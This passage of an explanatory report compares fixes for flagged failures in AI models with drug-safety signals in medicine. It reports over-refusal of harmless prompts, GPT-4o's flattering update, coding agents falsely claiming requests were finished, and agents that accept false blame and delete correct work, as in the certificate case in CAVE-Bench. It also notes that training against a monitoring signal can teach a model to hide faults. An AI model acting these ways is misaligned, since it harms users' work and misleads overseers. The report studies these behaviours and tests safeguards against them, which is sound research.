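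The ranking of the methods also changed with the model, so a developer can't choose a method from its results on someone else's model. AST was the worst at preserving harmless answers on all four smaller models, but on Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, its preservation score was 94.5, while AlphaSteer had the lowest, 74.8. AST's correction score on Scout was only 62.5, compared with 79.7 for AlphaSteer, so AST may have preserved more because it changed the model's behavior less.

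Having GPT-4o write the neighbors instead barely changed most methods' average scores, although CAST's preservation on Llama 8B fell further, to 60.6. The researchers also tuned the methods on separate prompts of the same types, including harmless neighbors, so a developer who tuned a patch only to stop harmful answers might do more damage. The study covers only steering, and retraining or filters may have different side effects.

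### Methods with fewer side effects

The simplest remedy for over-refusal is to add harmless prompts that sound harmful, paired with helpful answers, to the training data, but this doesn't always work. Lu and colleagues tested it on OR-Bench, a set of 1,319 such prompts. The share that Qwen2.5 7B answered rose from 34% to 53%, while Llama 3 8B's stayed at 59%.

Their own method, contrastive refinement, tries to reduce K before the model learns to refuse. In a preliminary stage, the researchers take 500 harmful prompts and 250 look-alikes and train the model to represent the two groups differently in its middle layers. They keep the later layers fixed during this stage and then do the ordinary safety training. The results compare models with and without the preliminary stage:

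| Model | OR-Bench prompts answered, without → with | Safe responses to harmful prompts, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34% → 71% | 95% → 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% → 85% | 93% → 91% |

This tradeoff is much better than that of most patches in PatchBench, but it still has drawbacks. In a head-to-head comparison of general answers, an AI judge preferred the new models' answers only about 46% of the time. Llama's score on a science quiz fell from 45% to 39%, and Qwen still refused 29% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts.

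Liu and colleagues instead add a term to the training objective based on how the model's internal signals vary. This cut refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 49% to 14% without lowering the model's scores on safety or general ability. The reason it works is less clear, because the paper's summary describes the term as penalizing variation concentrated in a few directions, but the formula rewards it.

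A model can also learn to think through an ambiguous request before deciding whether to answer. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) argue that the reasoning of current models is often a "rubber stamp" for a refusal they would have given anyway. To help a 1.5-billion-parameter model tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, they trained it to explore the harmful reading of a request in its reasoning and rewarded it separately for a safe final answer.

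Their model scored 0.930 on a combined measure of safety and willingness to answer harmless prompts. The same model trained with a reward only for its final answer scored 0.892, and an earlier 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.909. The combined measure is a quadratic mean, which favors lopsided results, so a model with 100% safety and 80% willingness scores 0.906, slightly above one with 90% for both. The method also puts more harmful material into the reasoning, so showing users the reasoning could create a new problem.

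Some faults are specific enough for a much narrower repair. *Mind the Gaps* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for fixing code models that write outdated commands because a software library has changed since their training. The method looks for the neurons that contribute most to the choice between the wrong token and the right one, then calculates a small change to what those neurons write into the model's internal signals. Neurons that are very active on unrelated prompts get smaller changes. On average, a repair alters less than 1% of the neurons in the model's feed-forward layers, which hold most of its weights.

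Across three models and 1,330 programming tasks, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.1% to 66.7%, while the best rival method reached 48.4%. To look for side effects, the researchers repaired the models on other programming problems, one at a time, and after each repair tested the model on 32 problems they had not used for repairs. A measure of how closely the code matched the reference solutions fell by 0.14% and 2.03% on the two larger models and by 4.11% on the smallest.

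These figures are encouraging, but each repair used the correct solution to a task, and the test was the same task in different words, so the figures don't show that the model can use the new command in other programs. The researchers also restored the original weights before each repair, so the side effects of hundreds of repairs in the same model remain unknown. They still recommend checking for lost abilities before accepting a patch.

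In the same experiment, corrections also interfered with each other. A typical repair has to change dozens or hundreds of tokens, many of which depend on the same neurons. When the researchers corrected the tokens one after another instead of together, the share of tasks solved fell by 34 percentage points, because later corrections kept undoing earlier ones. A team that patches flagged failures one by one may have a similar problem.

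*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated system that retrains small models on their logged failures. For each difficult case, it adds a similar input that needs a different answer, so the model also learns when not to apply the correction. When it retrains a model that was already fine-tuned, it mixes in some of the old training examples. It also rejects any new version that fails more than a couple of the cases the previous version got right.

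In seven tests on synthetic logs, this system improved the models' performance or kept it steady, while simple retraining on all the logs lowered scores by up to 43 points. The logs contained deliberate errors, so some of that loss came from the models learning wrong answers rather than applying correct fixes too broadly. The researchers work for Fastino Labs, which developed the system. They say repeated retraining stops making progress mainly because of chains of fixes that each introduce new failures.

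### A shorter-answer instruction in Claude Code

No law required either of the two changes described below, and each company withdrew its change within days. The companies published their accounts because something had gone wrong, so we can't tell from these cases how often a fix has side effects.

In April 2026 Anthropic prepared to release Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to write long answers. The company had noticed that the length made the model better at hard problems but used more tokens. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, staff added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The instruction limited the model to 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail.

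Anthropic tested the instruction internally for several weeks, measured no loss of quality, and released it with the model on April 16. After users complained that Claude Code had become worse, the company removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. In one of these tests, the instruction lowered performance by 3% on both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

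The fault was real, but text that looks like padding to a user can be part of how a model works through a problem, so limiting its length can also limit its reasoning. The instruction also applied to two older models, although the company had written it for the new one. Anthropic now tells its staff to restrict such changes to the model they are meant for and runs a broad set of tests after every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

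The size of the harm is uncertain. Anthropic found the 3% drop in one of a larger set of tests, after it had started looking for a problem, so chance may have exaggerated it. The drop appeared in two models, which makes it less likely to be due to chance alone. The company also says the instruction caused the harm in combination with other prompt changes.

The users' complaints can't settle the question, because two earlier changes had already made Claude Code worse. One was a bug that made the model lose its earlier reasoning. The other came in March, when Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning because users had complained that the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Based on its tests, Anthropic expected slightly worse answers and much less waiting. Users said they would rather have the better answers, and the company reversed the change on April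 7.

### A flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o was a planned improvement rather than a repair of one flagged failure, but it shows what can happen when a company trains on many user reports. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. A thumbs-down is a kind of flag, and OpenAI notes that it usually means something went wrong.

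But people also tend to give good ratings to answers that agree with them. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new model praised users too much, confirmed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before release, OpenAI had no test for flattery, and its trial with a small group of users relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that were now used as a reward in training, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in it. More generally, training a model against a signal that developers also use for monitoring can teach the model to hide a fault instead of correcting it.

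Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. The company weighed their doubts against good results from its automated tests and user trial, and launched the update. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

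OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the user ratings may have mattered less than OpenAI suggested, and other parts of the update more. The case also gives a reason not to dismiss every flag that lacks numbers, because the testers were right about the model even though OpenAI had no measurement of flattery that could have confirmed it.

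## What happens when a model is told to repair work that was correct?

Developers often hand a flagged failure to an AI system and let it write the fix. If the flag is a false alarm, the system should leave the work alone, but models often change it anyway. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, built 200 programming tasks from reports of bugs that someone had already fixed, so the right response was to change nothing. Telling the agents to reproduce the bug before changing the code solved only part of the problem, and it also made them leave the code alone when a bug was only partly fixed.

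### Repeated repair without tests

In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) measured what happens when a model repeatedly looks for bugs in the same program. They chose 20 competitive programming problems and 40 C++ solutions to each, some correct and some faulty. They told the model that a program might or might not contain bugs, and used its revised version as the input for the next turn. The model never saw test results, its earlier changes or a description of what the program was supposed to do. The researchers used hidden tests to check whether each version was correct.

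The repair rate is the probability that one turn makes a faulty program correct, and the damage rate is the probability that it makes a correct program faulty. The researchers tested two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model either rewrote the whole file or replaced one passage at a time. With greedy decoding, the rates were:

| Model and type of edit | Programs that started correct: repair / damage | Programs that started faulty: repair / damage |
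|---|---|---|
| Qwen, one passage | 0.041 / 0.424 | 0.004 / 0.440 |
| Gemini, one passage | 0.062 / 0.293 | 0.023 / 0.261 |
| Gemini, whole file | 0.040 / 0.165 | 0.101 / 0.073 |
| Qwen, whole file | 0.016 / 0.099 | 0.019 / 0.063 |

Both columns list damage and repair rates because a program can break on one turn and recover on a later one. When Qwen edited one passage at a time in programs that started correct, it broke a correct program on 42% of turns and repaired a faulty one on 4%. The 0.440 damage rate beside it, for programs that started faulty, is much less certain because few of those programs ever became correct. Repair exceeded damage in only one setting, where Gemini rewrote whole files that had started faulty. When the models sampled their tokens at random, damage exceeded repair in every setting.

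Many runs ended in a cycle. In one, Gemini checked a line that computed a length as l − k + 1. Its explanation supported that formula, but its edit removed the "+ 1". The next turn restored it, and the two edits kept alternating. Some cycles switch between a correct and a faulty program, so the result depends on when someone stops the loop. As with Deming's funnel, each correction responds only to the current state, and the model has no record that it just made the opposite change.

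Wang-Lin and colleagues also found a direction in Qwen's activations that tracks whether the model judges code to be buggy. Steering against it stopped the edits, which left every correct program intact and every faulty one unrepaired, so the model was no better at telling the two apart.

### When repairing everything helps

Suppose a share p of the work is correct, and a model tries to repair all of it, with repair rate α and damage rate β. (This α is not the false-alarm rate of a test.) After one pass, the correct share consists of the correct work that survived and the faulty work that the model repaired:

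p′ = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α

The change is

p′ − p = α − (α + β)p

This is positive only if p is below α/(α + β). In Qwen's setting with rates of 0.041 and 0.424, the break-even share is 0.041/0.465, or about 9%. In Gemini's best setting, it is 0.101/0.174, or about 58%. One pass would have these effects:

| Correct before the pass | Correct afterwards, Qwen (0.041 / 0.424) | Correct afterwards, Gemini (0.101 / 0.073) |
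|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 14% |
| 40% | 26% | 43% |
| 80% | 47% | 76% |

If the rates stay the same, further passes move the correct share toward α/(α + β), whatever its starting value. Qwen would reduce a collection from 80% correct to about 12% in five passes. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the same limit for a model that repeatedly revises its answer to one question.

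A low damage rate can outweigh a high repair rate when a model is already good, because it has far more correct answers to break than wrong ones to repair. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) calls this a base-rate effect. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) gives an older example. On a puzzle about tracking shuffled objects, the same correction method would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower it from 99% to 92.8%. These figures imply that the method repairs about 44% of wrong answers and breaks about 7% of correct ones. At those rates, it lowers accuracy when the model starts above about 87%.

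The calculation assumes that the rates fit the work being checked. Gemini's break-even share of 58% comes from programs that started faulty, so its damage rate was measured on programs that Gemini had just repaired. Gemini broke programs that had been correct from the start more often, on 16.5% of turns. Using that rate lowers the break-even share to about 38%, which is probably more realistic for a mixed collection. The repair rate is also likely to fall over several passes, because the remaining faults are harder to fix.

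The condition also assumes that repairing one fault does as much good as breaking one piece of correct work does harm. If leaving a fault in place does ten times as much harm as breaking something correct, the limit becomes 10α/(10α + β), and Qwen's rises from 9% to 49%.

If the model repairs only flagged work, p is the share of flags that are false alarms. Repairing all flagged work helps only if p is below α/(α + β).

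### Agents blamed for faults they did not cause

A model may be more willing to damage correct work when someone insists it is wrong. Mao, Qian and colleagues tested this in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) with CAVE-Bench, a set of 365 agent tasks in six domains. In every scored run, the work was correct before the agent received a false accusation. The agent had evidence supporting the work, but the facts needed to settle the matter were in outside systems it couldn't reach. The right response was therefore to keep the work and ask for the missing evidence.

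In one task, an infrastructure leader blames a mismatch on a website's approved setting for its security certificate. No replacement certificate exists, so deleting the setting would disable encrypted connections. GPT-5.6-Sol acknowledged this and deleted the setting anyway. Three other models kept it and asked the certificate provider to check.

The researchers ran 14 models in Claude Code and replayed later events, such as visits to the website, to see whether anything had broken:

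| Model | Runs in which it accepted blame | Runs in which it damaged correct work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 8.7% | 17.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 7.9% | 21.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.0% | 23.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| Hy3 | 17.0% | 30.7% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 29.2% | 37.7% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 33.5% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
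| Kimi K2.7 Code | 44.3% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 58.3% | 54.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.06% |

Weaker models mostly accepted the blame and then made the harmful change. Qwen 3.5 9B did this in 95% of its damaging runs. Stronger models more often found and cited the evidence that the work was correct, then damaged it anyway. Claude Opus 5 did this in about 59% of its damaging runs. Checking only the model's replies would miss much of this harm, because Opus 5 damaged work more than twice as often as it accepted blame.

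The results also depended on how the accusation reached the agent. When it was in the project's own files, agents accepted it and made the destructive change in 39.7% of runs. Automated flags often reach an agent through such files, so a false one could be especially persuasive. The results also varied with the coding tool. Grok 4.5 damaged work in 27% of runs in Claude Code and 43% in OpenCode.

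Mao and colleagues tried three safeguards on GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3, which together damaged work in 41.9% of runs without them:

| Safeguard | Runs with damage |
|---|---|
| An instruction to have new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work | 13.2% |
| A block on irreversible actions until the agent cites such evidence or a user confirms again | 11.9% |
| The same block, used only when the recent record suggests that the agent is wrongly accepting blame or ignoring evidence | 10.8% |

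All the accusations were false, so a safeguard that blocked every change would have scored perfectly. The study doesn't show how often the three safeguards would block a necessary repair, as the instruction to reproduce bugs first sometimes did in Gloaguen and colleagues' study. The tasks were also designed to tempt agents into harmful changes they couldn't rule out by checking, so the damage rates don't apply to ordinary work.

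### What accurate flags achieve

An accurate flag can be useful even if it contains almost no information. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave coding agents projects of 20 consecutive requests, each building on the code from earlier ones. Agents often reported a request as finished when hidden tests showed it wasn't. In one experiment, the researchers then told the agent only that verification had failed and let it try one repair.

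Five models repaired 29% to 45% of these missed failures when the message came in the same conversation. Sending a message after every failed request raised the share of completed projects by 8 to 16 percentage points. Repairs also protected later work. Claude Fable 5 failed the next request 5.7% of the time after a successful repair and 22.7% after an unsuccessful one, although the unrepaired failures may also have come from harder projects.

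Ten models got the same message in a new conversation, with no memory of writing the code. The share of projects whose final code passed every test rose by 1 to 22 percentage points, but the share in which the agent broke something that had worked also rose, by 3 to 9 points. The increase in breakage was clearly larger than chance for only four of the ten models. Cuadron and Gupta attribute the increase in breakage to the agent having to work out the code again before repairing it.

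More specific flags led to more repairs. Naming the failed tests raised GPT-5.6's repair rate in the same conversation from 30% to 46%, about as much as repeating the vague message for three rounds. In a new conversation, naming the tests raised Claude Opus 5.5's repair rate from 17% to 45%, but the share of repair attempts that broke a working test also rose, from 7% to 12%.

An agent can repair a failure without being told what changed if it can see the failure for itself. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had agents write programs for games and other tasks, then changed the environment so that the programs failed. Many of the programs' own checks raised no alarm. When the researchers called the Codex agent back without saying what had changed, it repaired 69 of 77 such failures in a submarine game and all 92 in two other domains. Two weaker models could repair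 few of their failures in one of those domains, so an accurate alarm would have helped them much less.

### A real failure blamed on the wrong part

A correctly flagged failure can still prompt a repair to something that didn't cause it. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, by having it rewrite its own written instructions after seeing a question it had failed and the correct answer. When the original instructions were sound, the rewrites fixed 28% of the model's failures but broke 31% of its correct answers. Most of its answers had been correct (79%), so its score fell by 19 points. When the instructions contained deliberately planted wrong rules, the rewrites fixed 25% of failures, broke 11% of correct answers and raised the score by 5.4 points.

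The planted rules gave the model something specific to correct, and it usually kept the rest of the instructions. Without planted rules, it tended to rewrite everything, including a line that kept answers short and in the required format. More than half of the newly broken answers failed because they were too long or in the wrong format. In He's second study, the model couldn't edit the format rules, and it broke only 5% to 7% of correct answers.

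He also tested an agent that answers questions about a shop by writing small programs. When the model was given a relevant failure and could change only the part of the agent that He had identified as responsible, its changes broke about 5% of correct answers, but the agent gained 11.2 points overall. When the model could rewrite the whole agent, the gain was only 4.4 points, and more than half of the working rewrites reproduced the original exactly. Outside an experiment, a developer may not know which part is responsible.

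Vague feedback led to worse results than a specific example. When He told the model only that it was weak in one category, rewriting the sound instructions lowered the score by an average of 38 points, about the same as rewriting them with no feedback at all (35 points). These averages come from only six and three rewrites, respectively.

False information can also be worse than none. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave models search results for questions that require combining several facts. Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 out of 100 with accurate results, 22.3 with no results and 4.7 with passages from the wrong pages. It recovered to 39.1 when only the early results were misleading. GPT-4o also did worst with the wrong passages. Both models date from 2024, and the task was answering questions rather than repairing work.

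### False alarms sent to newer coding agents

Cuadron and Gupta sent the "verification failed" message after every real failure and also after some correct submissions. They tested two agents from 2026, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, on the same 100 projects at each false-alarm rate.

| Share of correct submissions rejected | Projects completed, GPT-5.6 | Projects completed, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
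| No checks or messages | 44 | 49 |
| 0% | 60 | 64 |
| 10% | 58 | 64 |
| 30% | 46 | 61 |
| 50% | 47 | 53 |

At the 10% rate, GPT-5.6 received 147 false alarms and 58 true ones, so 72% of its flags were false. Responding to every flag still helped, because GPT-5.6 repaired 19 of the 58 real failures and broke only 3 of the 147 correct submissions. At the 50% rate, it repaired 14 failures and broke about 10 correct submissions, which left little benefit. Responding to the false alarms also used about a third of all model calls.

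After a false alarm, the agents resubmitted the code unchanged only about 1% of the time. More than 97% of their responses changed the code and still passed the hidden tests. Even so, the needless edits may have made the code harder to maintain or changed behavior the tests didn't cover.

False alarms led models to break working code more often in a new conversation than in the same one. In a new conversation, when 10% of correct submissions were rejected, the five models with complete results broke working code in 3.5% to 11.4% of their responses to false alarms. When they stayed in the same conversation, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra did so in less than 2% of these responses, averaged over all false-alarm rates.

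GPT-5.6 damaged correct work in 48% of CAVE-Bench runs but in only about 1.4% of its responses to false alarms in Cuadron and Gupta's study. There, it had the full specification and could run the code, so it could make a needless change and check that everything still worked. In CAVE-Bench, it couldn't check the accusation, and the obvious ways to comply were harmful.

### How accurate a flag has to be

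In code review, the same repair tool can help or harm depending on how many faults there are. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six small current models judge short programs and propose fixes for any they rejected. After corrections to the benchmark's labels, the models rejected 5.9% of correct programs and 99.2% of faulty ones. Of their fixes to faulty programs, 93% passed the tests, but 29% of their fixes to correct programs failed the tests or didn't run.

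If 10 of 100 programs are faulty, applying every proposed fix would repair about 9 and break 1 or 2. If only 1 of 100 is faulty, it would repair 0.9 on average and break 1.7. The damage rate is estimated from only 121 fixes and could be as low as 14%, in which case applying every fix would repair slightly more programs than it broke even when only 1 in 100 is faulty.

The studies that measured both rates imply very different limits on the share of false flags:

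| Model and task | Repair rate | Damage rate | Repairing every flag helps if the false share is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (2024), editing code without tests | 4% | 42% | 9% |
| Qwen3-4B (2025), rewriting sound instructions | 28% | 31% | 47% |
| Six small models (2026), reviewing short programs | 93% | 29% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 (2026), revising its own code in the same conversation | 33% | 2% | 94% |

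In the earlier example with 400 tested behaviors, 54% of the flags were false. Repairing every flagged behavior would do harm at the rates in the top two rows and good at the rates in the bottom two. The models in the top two rows are small and old, so their results are weak evidence about current systems. But GPT-5.6's 94% comes from programming tasks with clear specifications, and the same model can do badly when it can't check its work, as CAVE-Bench shows. A developer can measure its repair tool's damage rate by occasionally giving the tool work known to be correct, on a copy that no user depends on.

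## What have clinical trials and drug regulators learned from acting on safety signals?

In medicine, a safety signal is early evidence that a treatment may cause a particular harm. Doctors and regulators have acted on thousands of them, sometimes too soon or too late. Randomized trials make this record unusually informative, because the placebo group shows what would have happened to similar patients without the treatment.

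### Suppressing irregular heartbeats

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Patients with more of these beats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors in the 1980s often prescribed drugs to suppress the beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them saved lives.

According to Veeva's trial record, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, enrollment began in June 1987, and every patient first took the drugs openly. Only those who responded were then randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo for the main comparison. The drugs had therefore already corrected the flagged abnormality in the patients being compared.

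In April 1989 the researchers stopped two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients taking them were dying. The final report, *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* (1991), gives the deaths over an average of 10 months:

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
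| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients. The third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial until August 1991, when the researchers stopped the trial early for the same reason.

The extra beats did predict death, but there are two possible explanations for that. They might trigger a fatal rhythm, in which case suppressing them should help. Or the damaged heart muscle might cause both the extra beats and the fatal rhythm, in which case suppressing the beats would leave the danger in place. A drug also acts on the rest of the heart, so its total effect on deaths is:

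effect through the extra beats + effect through everything else the drug does

A heart monitor can show only whether drugs have stopped the irregular beats. Counting deaths measures the drugs' net effect on survival, which was harmful in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). According to the trial's 1991 report, the mechanism remained unknown.

Watching for milder side effects would not have revealed the harm, because fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks and nonfatal rhythm problems were about equally common with the drugs and with placebo. A single doctor could not easily have noticed it either. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports one-year survival of 90% with the drugs and 95% with placebo. A doctor treating 40 such patients would expect four deaths in a year instead of two, and would probably blame the patients'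 earlier heart attacks.

The response to CAST may have gone too far. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts that the trial justified a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label, for patients with a past heart attack and a weakened heart. But it argues that doctors then avoided flecainide in patients with quite different heart conditions, whom CAST had not studied. The objection is fair, though a lack of evidence of harm in those patients doesn't show that the drug is safe for them.

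### Aspirin and star signs

A false signal can also make a good treatment look useless for some patients. The Second International Study of Infarct Survival (ISIS-2) tested a month of daily aspirin in 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks. Within a month, 804 of the 8,587 patients in the aspirin group had died of heart or blood-vessel disease, compared with 1,016 of 8,600 in the other group. This 23% reduction in risk was far too large to be due to chance.

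The researchers then divided the patients by star sign. *Current misconception 3* (Peto, 2011) explains that they combined the signs that had the least promising results. Among patients born under Libra or Gemini, 150 died with aspirin and 147 without it. Among Capricorns, aspirin seemed to halve the death rate.

Such a result was likely. Each sign had about 150 deaths, too few to measure a 23% reduction reliably. Even if aspirin helped everyone equally, each sign would have about a 7% chance of showing no benefit, and the chance that at least one of the 12 would show none would be about 56%.

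Regulators have acted on subgroup results that were no more reliable than the one suggesting aspirin does not help Libras. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* describes a 1978 trial of 585 people who had had a transient ischemic attack (a brief blockage of blood flow to the brain). Aspirin did not seem to protect the 179 women from strokes, so the FDA approved it for this use only in men and did not include women until 1998.

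Peto recommends assuming that a treatment reduces risk by the same proportion in every group unless there was good reason before the trial to expect a difference. A researcher can specify one such comparison in advance and predict its direction. Peto also suggests looking at a more common outcome, such as the return of a cancer rather than death from it, because more events give steadier results. That means relying on a marker, as doctors did before CAST, but Peto recommends it only when the treatment has similar effects on the marker and on deaths in the trial as a whole.

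### A cancer signal for ezetimibe

In 2008 the SEAS trial reported more cancers among people taking ezetimibe, a cholesterol drug. The trial followed 1,873 people with a narrowed heart valve for about four years, giving them either a placebo or ezetimibe combined with simvastatin, an older cholesterol drug. *Protective Role of Lipid-Lowering Drugs in Breast Cancer* reports 105 cancers in the treated group and 70 in the placebo group (p = 0.01).

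Cancer was one of many possible harms in the trial. A p-value of 0.01 would be fairly strong evidence if cancer had been the main question, but researchers who check 100 types of event that a drug doesn't affect can expect about one result this extreme. *The safety and efficacy of Ezetimibe Plus Statins on ASVD* notes that the cancer risk in SEAS was unrelated to how much a patient's cholesterol had fallen, which is another reason for doubt.

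Two trials of ezetimibe much larger than SEAS, SHARP and IMPROVE-IT, were already under way. In 2008, Peto and colleagues pooled the cancer data from these two trials and left out SEAS, because the results that raise a suspicion can't also test it. There were 313 cancers in the ezetimibe groups and 326 in the comparison groups. If the drug had raised cancer rates by half, as SEAS suggested, about 383 of those 639 cases should have been in the ezetimibe groups.

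The follow-up in this early check was short. *Ezetimibe and Cancer* gives the average as 2.7 years in SHARP and 1.0 year in IMPROVE-IT, and cancers can take longer than that to appear. More people also died of cancer with ezetimibe than without it, 97 compared with 72, which could have been chance. Both trials therefore continued. SHARP followed 9,270 people for a median of 4.9 years and IMPROVE-IT followed 18,144 for 6 years, and neither found an increase in cancer.

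Some researchers remained uneasy, and *Clinical Efficacy and Safety of Ezetimibe on Major Cardiovascular Endpoints*, a 2015 analysis of several trials, still reported a trend toward more cancer. But the larger trials are much better evidence than SEAS, and withdrawing the drug in 2008 would have deprived some patients of its benefits. IMPROVE-IT later found that adding ezetimibe to simvastatin reduced the share of patients who had a serious cardiovascular event within seven years from 34.7% to 32.7%. The FDA had advised patients to keep taking their medicine while it investigated.

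### Screening hundreds of side effects

An adverse event is any medical problem that appears after treatment starts, whether or not the treatment caused it. A large trial can record hundreds of types of adverse events, so testing every common type at the 5% level would produce many false alarms.

Some harms are too rare to reach statistical significance in a trial. In a trial with two equal groups, an event that happens five times can't reach the 5% level on a standard two-sided test, even if all five cases are in the drug group. If those cases are liver failures, waiting for statistical significance before acting would be reckless.

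Statisticians often sort adverse events into three tiers. The first contains a few harms that researchers had reason to expect, each with its own planned test. The second contains unexpected events that are common enough to screen statistically. The third contains rare unexpected events, which doctors review case by case.

To screen the second tier, statisticians usually first group events by body system. MedDRA, the standard medical dictionary for this work, has 27 such groups. Grouping brings together events that may share a cause, such as nausea and vomiting. It also helps reviewers notice when different doctors have recorded the same problem under different names, which can hide a real harm by splitting it into several small counts.

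In 2004 the Merck statisticians Devan Mehrotra and Joseph Heyse proposed using these body-system groups to control the false discovery rate (the expected share of flags that are false alarms) at two levels. Their method applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure across body systems, with each system represented by its strongest signal, and across the event types within each system. It flags an event type only if that type passes at both levels.

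Suppose a trial records 40 event types in eight body systems. Irritability has a p-value of 0.002 and belongs to a system with only three event types, and nothing else stands out. An ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg correction at the 5% level compares the smallest of the 40 p-values with 0.05/40, or 0.00125, so irritability isn't flagged. The two-level method, with 5% at both levels, flags it because its system passes the threshold of 0.05/8, or 0.00625, and irritability itself passes the threshold of 0.05/3, or 0.017.

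The method gains this power by grouping event types into systems, so its results depend on the grouping. If irritability were the only signal in a system of 30 event types, its cutoff within that system would be 0.0017, and irritability would not meet it.

Scott Berry and Donald Berry published a Bayesian alternative the same year. For each event type, their model is:

log-odds with the drug = log-odds without the drug + θ

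The drug's effect, θ, has some probability of being exactly zero. Otherwise it comes from a bell curve whose center and width depend on the body system. The model estimates these quantities from all the events together, so the estimate for each event type also draws on data from other events in the same body system and, to a lesser extent, from those in other systems. It then calculates the probability that the drug raises the rate of each event.

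A rise in vomiting therefore counts for more if nausea and stomach pain have also risen. If the rise is isolated, its estimated size shrinks toward zero. This is usually sensible, but it can hide the harm from a drug that causes only one specific kind of damage.

During a large trial, an independent monitoring board of doctors and statisticians who don't work for the company usually decides what to do about a flag. They can see which group got the drug while the researchers can't. They have statistical limits for stopping the trial, but they also consider how serious the harm is, whether it makes biological sense and what patients would lose if the trial ended. CAST's designers had expected to test only for benefit, but its monitoring board had them include a limit for harm as well.

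### Vaccine alarms

*Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) covers three years of the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US monitoring project, and gives a rare count of how many automated alarms turn out to be real. Each week the system updated its vaccination and diagnosis records from eight health care organizations, which covered 9.2 million people a year. It monitored five vaccines for five to seven possible harms each. It raised a signal if the number of cases rose too far above the number in a comparison group or the number expected from past rates.

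Safety monitoring of five vaccines, with five to seven outcomes each, raised ten signals in three years, and nine were false. Chance explains some of the false signals, but probably not most. The monitoring made 25 to 35 comparisons, so if each had a 5% chance of a false signal over the whole period, we would expect only one or two.

The other causes were errors that no correction for multiple tests could remove. Some estimates of the normal disease rate were imprecise, some comparison groups were unsuitable, and doctors miscoded certain diagnoses or changed how they coded them. Yih and colleagues fixed several of these problems but expected others to recur in any such system.

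The investigators checked each signal before treating it as a risk. They read patients' charts, adjusted for differences between the groups and looked at whether cases clustered on particular days after vaccination.

The tenth signal led to a change in national vaccination policy. It appears to be the signal for MMRV, a single shot against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. *Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures* reexamined that signal using data on twice as many children. Fever-related seizures clustered 7 to 10 days after the measles-containing vaccines but not after the chickenpox vaccine alone, and they were more common after MMRV than after separate shots. CDC's *VSD MMRV Safety Study* estimates the difference at about one extra seizure for every 2,300 children.

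The system was useful even though nine of its ten signals were false. Ten investigations in three years was manageable, and one found a real risk that doctors could easily remedy by giving two shots instead of one. Announcing all ten as dangers could have discouraged people from getting safe vaccines.

### Rofecoxib

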